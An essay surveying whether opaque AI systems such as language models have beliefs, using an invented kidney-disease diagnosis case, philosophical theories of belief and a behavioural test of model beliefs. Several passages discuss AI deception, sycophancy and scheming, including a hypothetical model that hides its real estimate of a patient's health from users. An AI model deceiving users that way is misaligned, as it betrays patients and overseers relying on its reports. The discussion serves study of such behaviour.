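# Whether opaque AI systems believe and understand, and how to inspect their reasons

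## What makes an AI system opaque, and what is being asked about it

An AI system is opaque, or a black box, when people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow, in terms they understand, how it gets from one to the other. The best-known examples are large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train them to predict text and then usually train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. People describe these models in the words they use for one another, saying that a model "thinks" a patient is ill or "knows" the capital of France. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such descriptions are ever literally true. A more practical question is on what grounds a system takes something to be true, if it does.

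Medicine provides an example of why people want to know how an opaque system reaches its conclusions. An article from the Prindle Institute (2020), an ethics centre at DePauw University, discussed a system for reading mammograms that had found its own patterns in thousands of images. Nobody could readily explain which pattern it relied on. The system gave no reasons for its conclusions, so the experts who used it could not give them either.

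### From weights to an answer

A neural network does a very large amount of simple arithmetic. Its units are arranged in layers, and each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight (a number that sets how much that input counts), adds up the products and applies a function to the total. For example, a unit with inputs 3 and 2 and weights 0.5 and −1 gets a total of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. If its function turns negative totals into zero, it passes on 0. If the weight on the 3 were 1 instead, it would pass on 1. The numbers a network computes internally while processing an input are its activations, and the last layer produces its output. The network computes new activations for every input using the same weights, which are fixed after training.

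Nobody chooses the weights by hand. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) illustrates the process with an imaginary credit-scoring network, SmartCredit. Its programmers start with millions of old cases, each with the score a human assessor gave. The network produces a score for a case, and the training procedure measures the error and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. This is repeated many times. Nothing in the starting network is specific to credit, so with other training data it could have ended up predicting people's political affiliation or favourite films.

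A language model works similarly, with text as both input and output. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes it, the text is first split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token becomes a long list of numbers. At the start, the list for "cat" carries information about that token alone. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "sat" may eventually also encode that "cat" is its subject. The model uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "The cat sat on the", it assigns some probability to "mat", some to "banana" and some to "aardvark". A program picks a fairly probable token, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again.

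Training for commercial models has two main phases. The first, longer phase adjusts the weights until the model predicts existing text well, and the second pushes it towards responses that people or other AI systems rate highly. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that this gives sceptics an argument, since the prediction phase rewards plausible continuations and puts no direct pressure on the model to represent the truth. A network might still come to represent the world because doing so improves its predictions, but it takes experiments to find out whether any network has.

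### Why having every number is not enough

In Cappelen and Dever's story, a customer named Lucie applies for a mortgage. SmartCredit gives her a score of 550 on a scale that runs to 1,000, and the bank turns her down. When she asks why, the bank shows her a diagram of the network, which has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections, each with its own weight. It also shows her own data, a list of around 100,000 whole numbers, and lets her watch the calculation run until it produces 550. Lucie points to a number in the middle, 13,483, and asks what it means about her creditworthiness. The bank answers that it means nothing by itself. She then asks whether the reason was her low income, the late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank can show her where each of these appears in the input, but it doesn't know how the network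 used them.

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or state withholds the system's workings. The second is lack of expertise, where the workings are available but the person looking at them isn't trained to read them. The third comes from machine learning itself and is a mismatch between the computation and human concepts. A disclosure law can address secrecy and training can address lack of expertise, but neither removes the mismatch. Lucie's bank has disclosed its system's workings, though an actual lender might not, and she could hire an engineer to read them. She would still have no answer, because the steps of the calculation don't correspond to concepts like "low income" or "late payment" that would let a person follow an argument.

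Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, describes a neural network as a "mathematical glass box". Every operation in it is computable and open to view, but seeing them all does not reveal how the system reached its conclusion. He contrasts this with "fathomable" systems, whose every calculation a person could work through in reasonable time, and merely "intelligible" ones, which a person can inspect bit by bit. A simple linear regression is fathomable. A very long list of rules may be too much to take in at once, but it is intelligible because each rule makes sense when read. A deep network is neither fathomable nor intelligible. Zerilli borrows an explanation from the psychologist David Marr, who wrote in 1977 of processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". If a network is like that throughout, no complete account of it is much shorter than the calculation.

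Goldstein and Levinstein collect experiments in which researchers read meaningful information from a network's activations, so the mismatch looks less complete than Lucie's bank assumed.

Opacity is also not unique to machines. Zerilli's classification puts human beings in the same class as deep networks, and Cappelen and Dever remark that looking inside a human reveals brain tissue. People routinely credit each other with beliefs without inspecting any neurons, so opacity alone cannot show that a system has no beliefs. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Deflating Deflationism* that we have more evidence about other people, who have bodies like ours and act much as we do, whereas with a chatbot we have only the conversation.

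### Belief, knowledge and understanding

In the sense philosophers use, to believe something is to take it to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) notes that people can believe something without thinking about it at the time. Most adults, for example, believe that they have heads but rarely think about it. Believing also doesn't imply doubt or hesitation, as "I believe so" can in ordinary English. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a paper on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, observes that there is no universally accepted theory of what it is to believe something, and that ascribing beliefs to AI systems risks making them out to be more human than they are.

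Knowledge requires more than belief. The belief must be true, and on most accounts the person must also have good grounds for it, so a lucky guess does not count.

In *Group Understanding*, Kenneth Boyd gives a minimal account of understanding why a claim is true. The person must accurately represent the claim and the reasons that support it, and grasp how those reasons bear on the claim. Grasping is the contested part. Roughly, it is what a medical student lacks if they have memorised that diabetes harms the kidneys but can do nothing further with that fact. People can also understand the same thing to different degrees.

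### Two doctors and a model

In an invented case, two doctors, A and B, and a language model, C, go through the same patient's record and reach the same conclusion, P, that the patient has chronic kidney disease. Doctor A believes P because of Q, the patient's long-standing diabetes. Doctor B believes P because of R, the patient's long-standing high blood pressure. C outputs P and gives both Q and R as reasons.

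Diabetes and high blood pressure can each damage the kidneys over the years, so Q and R are each evidence that P is true and part of the explanation of why it is true. Actual doctors would also want blood and urine tests, and the example assumes that all three have the same results, which are suggestive but not decisive. The case has the same structure as one of Boyd's, in which two historians have each identified one real cause of the fall of Rome.

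C appears to have done best, because it gave both reasons. But it is unclear whether C believes P, or whether Q and R influenced its output.

Part of the trouble is that the word "reason" has two meanings. Sometimes a reason is just a fact that supports a claim, whether or not anyone has noticed it. At other times people mean the reason for which somebody actually holds the claim, which may be different. In an example from the philosopher Dwayne Moore, a student named Trent believes that he should ask questions in class. One reason for him to believe this is that Sonya will notice him, but he believes it because the professor is grading on participation. Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* explains that this link separates the good reasons that help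 to justify a person's belief from those the person merely happens to have. Bondy and Carter point out in *Well-Founded Belief* that people with good reasons for a belief quite often hold it for other, bad ones.

A belief can also have mere causes, which bring it about without being anyone's grounds for it. A knock on the head could be one. A good reason can also act as a mere cause; *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) raises this possibility. Suppose Doctor B reads about the high blood pressure, is so alarmed that she turns to the wrong page, and concludes P from another patient's test results. R supports P and led B to believe P, but B does not believe P on the basis of R.

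Now suppose the doctors gave C a list of possible diagnoses, and C output P because kidney disease was at the top. The position on the list is a mere cause. Q and R, which C printed afterwards, are true of the patient and support P, but they played no part in producing the answer. A doctor reading the output could not tell this from a case in which C output P because of Q and R.

The difference matters for judging whether a system has lied. Someone who says something false but believes it is mistaken, because lying requires believing that what you say is false. So if C told the patient that nothing was wrong, whether it lied would depend on whether it believed P. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers define deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate) by a model's beliefs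 and intentions, and that MASK, a test of lying, assumes that models have beliefs a tester can elicit. Those beliefs may be hard to identify. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that whatever beliefs language models have change with context far more than those of people or animals, and that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

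The same problem arises for a listener deciding whether to trust an expert. A patient cannot fully check a specialist's reasoning, and the Prindle Institute's *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse* notes that non-experts therefore judge a supposed expert partly by whether they can give reasons and respond to criticism. C gives reasons, but if those reasons played no part in producing its answer, the patient is worse off than with a machine that gives none, because the reasons are a misleading sign of expertise.

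### Two uses of "deflationary"

Writers use the word "deflationary" for largely unrelated views. A deflationary account of belief holds that believing P requires only being disposed to act, reason and perhaps feel as someone who believes P would, whatever the machinery inside. Eric Schwitzgebel defends a view of this sort under a different name in *Superficialism About Belief*. Henry Shevlin's *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) similarly classes belief as a "shallow" concept, meaning that whether it applies to a system depends little on the system's architecture.

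A deflationary account of groups treats a group's state as only the sum of its members' states. On the version Boyd describes, a group believes P if and only if all or most of its members believe P. On an inflationary account, the group's belief does not depend solely on what its members believe.

An AI system could count as believing something on one of these accounts but not on the other. Suppose C is a team of nine copies of a model, each reading a different part of the record, with a rule that combines their findings into one report. Whatever the doctors ask, the team answers consistently with P and draws the right consequences from it. On a thin account of belief, the team believes P. But suppose only two of the nine copies would output P when questioned alone, and only those two believe P on the thin account. Then, on the deflationary account of groups, the team does not believe P,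 because most of its members do not.

Confusingly, Grzankowski and colleagues use "deflationists" for people who deny that language models have minds at all, which is nearly the opposite of the thin sense. A thin account makes belief easy to have, so someone who accepts one is probably what they call an inflationist. They are modest inflationists themselves, since they allow talk of a model's beliefs because belief is "metaphysically undemanding", but urge more caution about consciousness. It is simplest to call thin accounts of belief "superficialism", as Schwitzgebel does, and to keep "deflationary" for groups.

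## Choosing a standard for belief

Doctors A and B believe that the patient has chronic kidney disease. Whether C, the language model, believes it too depends partly on C and partly on what counts as believing, which philosophers disagree about a great deal. On some accounts, a long enough conversation with C would be enough to find out. On others, we would have to find a particular kind of state inside the network, or show that C is conscious. So we have to choose a standard for belief before we can learn much from testing C.

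### Superficialism

Schwitzgebel calls an account of a property superficial if it makes having the property depend only on facts that are fairly easy to observe. A superficialist about cats, for example, might accept a robot as a cat if it looked and acted enough like one. On purely behavioural versions of a superficial account of belief, what a thing believes depends only on what it does and would do. Even a lump of balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it would always act and react exactly as a person with that belief does. No actual lump of wood could do this, but the example illustrates that, on these versions, a thing's material and mechanism don't matter in themselves.

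Schwitzgebel's own version also includes feelings and inferences. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous tends to say so when asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, and think a little less of the taste of a friend who wears them. These tendencies have exceptions (the person might hide their opinion to spare a sensitive friend's feelings), and no finite list covers them all. But for Schwitzgebel, having the belief is just having this pattern robustly. He compares beliefs to personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain makes them outgoing, but a person with all the same tendencies and a very different brain would be just as extraverted.

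Schwitzgebel bases part of his case on what people would naturally say. One example is an alien whose inner workings differ from ours as much as possible. It sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees on our internet, recoils, and exclaims something in its own language that it says only about things that repel it. It wouldn't buy a pair except as a joke. Schwitzgebel suggests that most of us would say the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. By contrast, it seems wrong to attribute that belief to a being whose inner workings are almost exactly like ours but which has no tendency to avoid, criticise or dislike plaid dungarees.

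He also argues from the purpose of the word "belief". You want to know what a friend thinks of plaid dungarees so that you know what to buy her and what she privately thinks of your new boyfriend, who wears them. Her inner architecture matters to you only so far as it supports all that. If philosophers reserved "belief" for beings with insides like ours and called the same pattern in other beings "schmelief", people would want a third word for what the two have in common. They would use it for new acquaintances, whose insides they know nothing about, and would soon have no need for the other two words.

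AI systems complicate this, because nobody knows whether they feel anything. Schwitzgebel therefore defines belief*, which leaves consciousness out. A language model has the belief* that P if:

- it consistently outputs P, or something to the same effect, when someone asks it directly about P;
- it frequently outputs P, or something to the same effect, when P is relevant to other text it is producing;
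- it rarely outputs denials of P, text that would naturally read as a claim of ignorance about P, or denials of what plainly follows from P given its other beliefs*;
- when P and other things it believes* plainly imply Q, and Q matters to the text it is about to produce, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes a later output of Q easier;
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

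So C would have to do more than print the diagnosis. If a doctor asks C about painkillers without mentioning kidneys, C should warn against ibuprofen, which can harm damaged kidneys. It should not then call the kidneys healthy in a referral letter. If it also believes* that people with kidney disease need regular blood tests, it should recommend them for this patient. It should keep the diagnosis when the doctor merely sounds doubtful, but drop it if better tests show that the kidneys are fine. A doctor could check all of this without knowing anything about C's activations.

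Schwitzgebel keeps the conditions vague on purpose, because people's beliefs have vague boundaries too. When he questioned Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025, it said that the element two places to the right of manganese was iron. It then listed manganese, iron and cobalt in order, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He denied that this model, since superseded, had any belief* about which element it was. But he thought models' answers about the capital of France were already stable enough to say that they probably had a belief* about that. He advises asking whether ascribing a belief is good enough for the purpose at hand. For a nursing robot, the purpose might be finding the pills. If somebody secretly moves them and the robot goes to the old drawer, the natural explanation is that it believes they are still there.

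The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two standard objections to accounts like this. One is that no single belief leads to a particular behaviour on its own. People who believe that it will rain take an umbrella only if they also believe that umbrellas keep rain off and want to stay dry. A definition of the belief therefore has to mention other beliefs and desires, which need defining in turn. Schwitzgebel, following the philosopher David Lewis, responds by defining all these states together, by their places in one network that connects to behaviour and experience.

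The other objection is that people can believe things without showing it. A Muscovite who thought Stalin's purges wrong in 1937 would have kept quiet. The reply is that he would have spoken up if it had been safe, and a similar reply applies to C. Suppose the hospital has instructed C never to give a diagnosis, so it answers "I can't comment on that". A tester can delete the instruction and ask again. But if C refuses because of its training, there is no instruction to delete, and it is much harder to tell how C would otherwise respond.

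### Interpretationism

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett are the philosophers best known for interpretationism. On this view, an interpreter supposes that a system has a whole set of beliefs and desires, assumes that it acts rationally on them, and checks how well this predicts its behaviour. Dennett wrote that anything whose behaviour this method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). Schwitzgebel counts the view as superficialist because the facts that guide the interpreter are all about behaviour and surroundings. The umbrella example is less of a problem for this view, though, because the interpreter never tries to match one belief with one piece of behaviour.

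Several philosophers have noticed that this standard favours language models. David Chalmers, quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), says that if the view is correct, they plausibly have beliefs and desires. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, cite as evidence that a model can draw a picture out of keyboard characters and make up a name for one part of it. If models only pass on meanings from the text they learned from, as a library does, it is hard to see where the new name gets its meaning. Its meaning is easier to explain if the model intended to name that part. Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

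Another question is which thing has the beliefs. Thousands of people may be talking to the same model at once, and its outputs in one conversation may contradict its outputs in another. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman think it is a mistake to look for one set of beliefs belonging to the model as a whole. As Goldstein explains in a comment on pauldfr's blog, they treat each conversation as roughly its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires. If C diagnoses kidney disease on Monday and rules it out on Tuesday in a new conversation, then on their view two agents have disagreed, and neither has changed its mind. This view is a natural one for an interpretationist, since a set of beliefs that predicts Monday's conversation may be useless for predicting Tuesday's. It also makes a finding about belief less useful to a hospital, which mostly wants to know what C will output next time.

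Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go further than most interpretationists. They start from everyday observations, for example that ChatGPT understood a question and answered it. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, reconstruct the argument, nothing can answer a question without the beliefs and intentions that make its response an answer, so whatever justifies calling the response an answer also justifies ascribing those beliefs and intentions. A sceptic will reject the starting observation and say that ChatGPT only produced text that looks like an answer. Cappelen and Dever reply that we don't demand more evidence than this when we watch people. They even argue that studying a network's internal mechanisms can't help anyone discover its mental states.

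### Representationalism

Most philosophers of mind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, accept at least the core of a different view, that to believe P is to have an inner state that represents P and plays the right role in thought and behaviour. In Jerry Fodor's version, the state is something like a sentence in an internal language, and it must be available for drawing conclusions and working out how to get what one wants. In Fred Dretske's version, a state represents something by having the function of indicating it. Some marine bacteria, for example, contain tiny magnets whose function is to indicate a direction. The magnets line up with the Earth's magnetic field and guide the bacteria down, away from oxygen-rich water that is toxic to them. Dretske denied that the bacteria have beliefs, because belief requires a whole array of such indicators, some of them acquired by learning,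 ready to guide behaviour together.

The best reason to consider a system's internal workings is probably a thought experiment from 1981, in which the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine now called Blockhead. It has a database of every possible conversation, looks up whatever the user has typed and prints the stored reply. It could converse as sensibly as a person, so by a behavioural standard it would apparently have beliefs, even though it only looks things up. Millière and Buckner point out that language models don't literally work this way, since they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But this is a difference in internal workings, so anyone who relies on it to distinguish language models from Blockhead already accepts that internal workings matter.

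Representations with reusable parts would also explain why anyone who can think that dogs are insipid and cats are resplendent can normally also think that cats are insipid and dogs are resplendent. If each thought were a separate, unstructured state, this would be a coincidence. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) define beliefs as relations to structured mental representations. They leave it to psychologists to identify those relations by studying how people acquire, store and change their beliefs. They think a scientific account of belief has to describe these underlying structures and processes, and that Schwitzgebel's doesn't.

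Schwitzgebel doesn't object to studying the machinery, but he replies that the result is a science of human belief, or perhaps of mammalian belief. He argues that ruling out AI belief merely because the architecture is different would cut inquiry short. He adds that personality psychologists aren't unscientific for describing extraverts without mentioning neurons. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of the discomfort people typically feel when they encounter evidence against their beliefs. If a theory makes that discomfort part of what belief is, it implies that a system that calmly accepted correction would have no beliefs, which seems a strange conclusion.

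Schwitzgebel also raises a problem about storage in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023). Someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Presumably the brain does not store a separate sentence for each of these beliefs, but it is unclear which ones it does store. Representationalists can answer that the unstored beliefs are ones a person would readily infer from the stored ones. This concedes quite a lot to dispositionalism, since most of what people believe would then depend on what they are disposed to infer.

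For C, the standard is demanding. According to Millière and Buckner, an internal state represents something only if it reliably carries information about that thing and the system uses the information to produce its output. The state must also be capable of being wrong. If a frog's neurons fire at flies and sometimes at bees, and we describe them as detecting "flies or bees", they never make a mistake. To call the response to a bee an error, we have to say what the neurons are supposed to detect. Naturalistic theories usually answer this by looking at what evolution or learning selected the neurons for.

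In the patient's case, this means a pattern of activations that tracks whether someone has kidney disease, affects what C outputs, and would be wrong if the patient were healthy. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) adds other requirements, including that the state be coherent with others like it. Goldstein and Levinstein look for dispositions to act as well as internal representations.

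C could meet this standard without anybody knowing it, because whether it has a state that represents the patient as ill doesn't depend on whether people can read that state. So on a representational account, an opaque system could have beliefs, but its opacity prevents people from establishing that it does. C's behaviour gives them some indirect evidence, though weaker evidence than they have about one another's beliefs.

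### Views that require consciousness

Although Schwitzgebel invented belief* for systems that may feel nothing, in his fuller view experience is part of belief proper. When we say that a friend believes something, we mean something about the confidence or surprise she would feel as well as what she would do. A clearer example is someone who calls the dungarees lovely while inwardly thinking them hideous. A being with no experiences would have a large part of the pattern but lack another large part, so Schwitzgebel classes it as at best an in-between case. C could therefore fully qualify as having a belief* and still only partly qualify as a believer. He expects people to forget the asterisk and the meaning of "believes" to change accordingly.

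Cangelosi (2024), in *Can AI Know?*, challenges people who refuse to credit AI with knowledge. The traditional analysis of knowledge doesn't mention experience, so anyone who accepts the analysis must also accept that an AI system might know things. So might a philosophical "zombie", an imaginary being that behaves like a person but feels nothing. Anyone who can't accept this has to change the analysis.

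The dilemma has less force against Schwitzgebel than it seems to, because the traditional analysis of knowledge includes belief. If belief involves experience, so does knowledge, without any change to the wording. Cangelosi therefore needs a separate argument that AI systems can believe. In *Believing Bots* (2024), a reply to critics, he argues that AI systems can have dispositional beliefs and not merely dispositions to believe. Someone who learned years ago that Paris is in France has a dispositional belief even when asleep. Someone who has never added 245 and 382 is merely disposed to believe that they make 627, and will believe it after doing the sum. If C has something like the sleeper's belief, it needn't be experiencing anything at the time. Schwitzgebel could still answer that the sleeper would have experiences if woken, and that C perhaps never would.

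This standard is the hardest to apply in practice because researchers do not agree on a test for consciousness in machines. Schwitzgebel doubts that they soon will, since every proposed test relies on assumptions that supporters of rival theories can reasonably reject. Examining the network's internals would not help much if researchers did not know what to look for.

### Views that require answering to norms

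People criticise one another for their beliefs but not for their headaches. A doctor who believes both that a patient has kidney disease and that the patient's kidneys are healthy has made a mistake, even if nobody ever acts on either belief. Some philosophers conclude from this that belief is by nature subject to a norm, such as that one should believe only what is true.

Camila Hernandez Flowerman uses this literature to argue that language models, given their structure, may be unable to believe anything. Some philosophers deny that there are any norms of belief. Others, whom she calls mere constitutivists, accept a norm but only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense, roughly as part of what the word "belief" means. Normativists think the norm has real force. She argues that if either the constitutivists or the normativists are right, language models can't have beliefs or intentions.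 This is a strong conclusion because even the trivial sort of norm would exclude them.

If belief has no norms of its own, as Papineau (2013) maintains in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, that leaves room for models to believe things. Papineau agrees that people sometimes ought to form their beliefs in certain ways, but he thinks this "ought" always comes from something more general, such as moral or personal value. For example, a doctor should get the diagnosis right because a patient's health depends on it, and no special rule about belief is needed to explain why.

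For a normativist, whether C has beliefs depends largely on what it takes to be subject to a norm. It might require only that there be a fact about when the system has gone wrong. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that training on human preferences can establish such a fact, because it selects internal states partly for their contribution to factually accurate outputs. C would then be making an error by standards it acquired in training if it represented a healthy patient as ill. But a normativist may also require C to recognise the norm and revise its beliefs because of it. Correcting a contradiction when a doctor points it out would be some evidence of that, but not conclusive evidence, since training to produce agreeable text could have the same effect.

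### The argument from next-word prediction

Many people think a language model fails every serious standard for belief because it only predicts the next word. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a bare-bones model doesn't "really" know anything, because at a fundamental level it only predicts sequences.

Shanahan's remark was narrower than many readers assumed, because it was about the bare model, and a chatbot is a larger system built around it. In the 2022 paper, he allowed that the idea of the whole system having beliefs at least makes sense. He still denied that a chatbot can take full part in human talk about truth, since it doesn't inhabit the world that speakers share. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects the reductionist reading of his earlier paper. He regrets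 having written that many tasks that demand intelligence can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and would now write "cast as". He still thinks "belief" in its full sense is the wrong word.

Cappelen and Dever argue against the cruder version, that a chatbot is just "autocomplete on steroids". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A van Gogh is pigment in oil and also a masterpiece. The sceptic could get from "predicts text" to "only predicts text" by adding that text prediction fully explains everything the system does, but nobody knows how to show this. And if "everything the system does" leaves out understanding and answering questions, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) adds that it is arbitrary to stop at text prediction, since one could equally call the model a number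 cruncher. If its training objective is a reason to describe it at the higher level of predicting words, there may be similar reasons to use still higher-level descriptions.

Grzankowski and colleagues say the argument works only if explaining a model's output as prediction conflicts with explaining it by beliefs, and is the better explanation. They doubt that either condition usually holds. Doctor A's neurons explain why she reached for her prescription pad, but so does her belief about the patient, and most people see no conflict. Predicting the next token is also not one simple activity. To continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to complete a syllogism, and it might learn to do so by learning some logic.

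They also find the prediction story uninformative because it fits both a model that matches superficial patterns and one that has learned a general skill, so it doesn't help predict which tasks the model will fail. But saying that C believes the patient has kidney disease implies that it will warn against ibuprofen. The claim might turn out false, but a doctor can use it to decide what to check.

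They make an exception for consciousness. Human writing is full of descriptions of experience, and a system trained to continue such writing would produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Here the explanations do seem to compete, so the argument is much stronger against C's reports of feelings than against its having beliefs.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) contains a subtler version, on which training limits what a model's beliefs could be about. Since training only rewards predicting tokens, the argument goes, any beliefs a model has would be about statistical relations between tokens. C would have beliefs about which words tend to follow "long-standing diabetes", but none about a patient. This is a problem for representationalists who appeal to function, and Millière and Buckner grant that next-token prediction alone doesn't seem suited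 to giving a network's states the function of tracking the world. They favour the answer that the later phase of training rewards being right about the world as well as sounding likely. If they are right, what a model can have beliefs about depends on how its developers trained it, and very little on the fact that it outputs one token at a time.

### Whether thin standards let in too much

Superficial standards may be too lenient. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold, and one can predict it quite well by supposing that it wants the room warm and believes that it isn't. A program that sorts numbers puts 5 before 6, so perhaps it believes that 5 is less than 6. One could also ask whether a program that converts GIF images to JPEGs believes that JPEG is the better format, and it isn't obvious where such attributions should stop.

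Lederman and Mahowald accept that interpretationism is compatible with very simple creatures having attitudes. One can accept this by treating "belief" as a label that requires very little. An observer could then ascribe almost anything to an adding program, even opinions about which sums please God, and the interesting question would be whether the program does anything to make the ascribed beliefs accurate. Adding correctly helps make beliefs about sums accurate, but not beliefs about God. This usage is reasonable for some technical purposes, but it leaves a judge of C very little to decide.

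The better reply is that thin standards demand more than the examples suggest. The sorting program outputs 5 before 6 and does nothing else with the information. It can't answer a question about it, draw a conclusion from it or revise it in light of evidence, so it fails most of the conditions for belief*, as does the thermostat. An interpretationist can add that talk of beliefs is useless here, because "it switches on below 18 degrees" is simpler and predicts just as well. No such simple rule predicts C's behavior.

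Some writers set a very low standard for belief. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (Ma and Valton, 2023) takes the main mark of believing something to be a disposition to reason and act in ways consistent with its truth. It counts "There's a 72% chance that Patient A has medical condition m" as a belief that a medical program can hold. By this measure, a simple risk calculator in a doctor's office might believe that the patient is probably ill. It would not have the belief*, because only the doctor draws any further conclusion from the number. Ma and Valton say that little in their argument would change if such programs had only "belief-like states", and that seems the better phrase for the calculator.

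Blockhead is a more serious problem for superficialists than thermostats are, because it would pass every conversational test. A superficialist can say that such a machine would have beliefs* and that this is harmless, since belief* was never meant to settle what happens inside it. Anyone who finds that answer unacceptable has a reason to prefer representationalism.

### Which standard to use

A judge can assess C without first finding out which philosophical account of belief is true. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that people state which sense of "belief" they mean. For instance, if C has an inner state that meets Fodor's conditions, it has what they call an F-belief. They argue that an F-belief is a real mental state, even if human belief turns out to involve much more.

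The choice can then depend on the purpose. A doctor who wants to know whether C will take the diagnosis into account when it recommends drugs needs only belief*. Someone who suspects C of deceiving its users needs more, because if C hid its real estimate of the patient's health and kept up the pretence in every conversation, it would meet the conditions for believing* the falsehood. A tester may never see C act on its real estimate, even if, as a superficialist will reply, the deception would be pointless unless C did so somewhere. This is a good reason to look for the estimate inside the network.

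Opacity doesn't rule out belief under either superficial or representational standards. It also doesn't prevent us from finding out about a system's beliefs under the superficial standards, but it makes it harder to show that C has a belief under the representational ones.

| Standard | What a judge must show about C | Does anyone have to open the network? |
|---|---|---|
| Superficialism (belief*) | Its outputs fit P across many kinds of question, include what follows from P, and stay stable without new evidence | No |
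| Interpretationism | Crediting it with P, along with other beliefs and desires, predicts its behaviour well | No |
| Representationalism | It has an internal state that stands for P, can be mistaken and guides its outputs | Yes, to establish the belief; behaviour gives only indirect evidence |
| Consciousness required | It has experiences of the kind that go with believing P | Perhaps, but researchers have no agreed test |
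| Norms required | It is subject to a norm such as believing only what is true | It depends on the norm; Hernandez Flowerman argues from the structure of language models in general |

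## Testing for belief from behaviour

One piece of behaviour rarely settles what someone believes, but several together can. If a colleague says that it will probably rain, packs an umbrella and bets on rain, we can reasonably say that she thinks so. A tester can do much the same with C, because both belief* and interpretationism make belief a matter of how a system behaves. The tester asks C about one patient in many different ways and checks whether a single degree of belief accounts for all the answers.

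### One number behind sixteen answers

In September 2026, Alex Smolin, an economist in Toulouse, and Bryan Wilder, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, published a test of this kind in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They assume that, in each case, a model has a single degree of belief that something is true, a number z between 0 and 1. They can't observe z directly, so they infer it from some of the model's answers and use it to predict the rest. If the predictions are good, it is useful to describe the model as having beliefs, which is roughly what an interpretationist requires.

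One of their three domains was screening for chronic kidney disease, with patients from a US national health survey. One patient was a 70-year-old man who reported neither diabetes nor high blood pressure. For each patient, the model received sixteen prompts, which asked for:

- the probability that the patient has the disease, as a number;
- the same judgement on two five-point scales, one of them running from "very unlikely" to "very likely";
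- a plain decision about whether to recommend screening;
- four decisions with a stated threshold, for example to screen if the probability is at least 10%;
- four decisions about a bet that wins 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if the patient is ill and loses one point if not;
- four decisions with stated costs, for example that missing an ill patient is nine times as bad as screening a healthy one.

The last three groups match one another. A bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking, on average, if the chance of winning is above one third. Screening is also worthwhile when the chance of a case is above one third, if a missed case is twice as bad as an unnecessary test. So the tester can reword the problem without changing the best decision.

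Smolin and Wilder collected these answers for 500 patients and did the equivalent in two other domains. In one, the model read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the other, it read about a social-science experiment and judged whether the average result would be higher in one condition than in the other. They tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

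A hidden number can explain anything if there is no limit on how it can affect behaviour. A long enough decimal could store all sixteen answers in its digits and so "predict" them all. Smolin and Wilder prevent this with a monotonicity constraint, which requires the model to become more likely to screen the patient or accept the bet as z increases. They also require the probabilities a model reports to equal z on average, which fixes the scale. Using two hidden numbers instead of one, or more flexible curves, gave no detectable improvement.

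They fitted the relationship between z and each kind of answer on one set of cases, then tested it on cases they had kept back. For each of these, they estimated z from the three probability judgements alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also predicted the judgements from the decisions. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and accounted for about 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Weak models did much worse. For the best models, the reported probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. So if C is a strong model, a doctor can probably find out its degree of belief by asking it for a probability.

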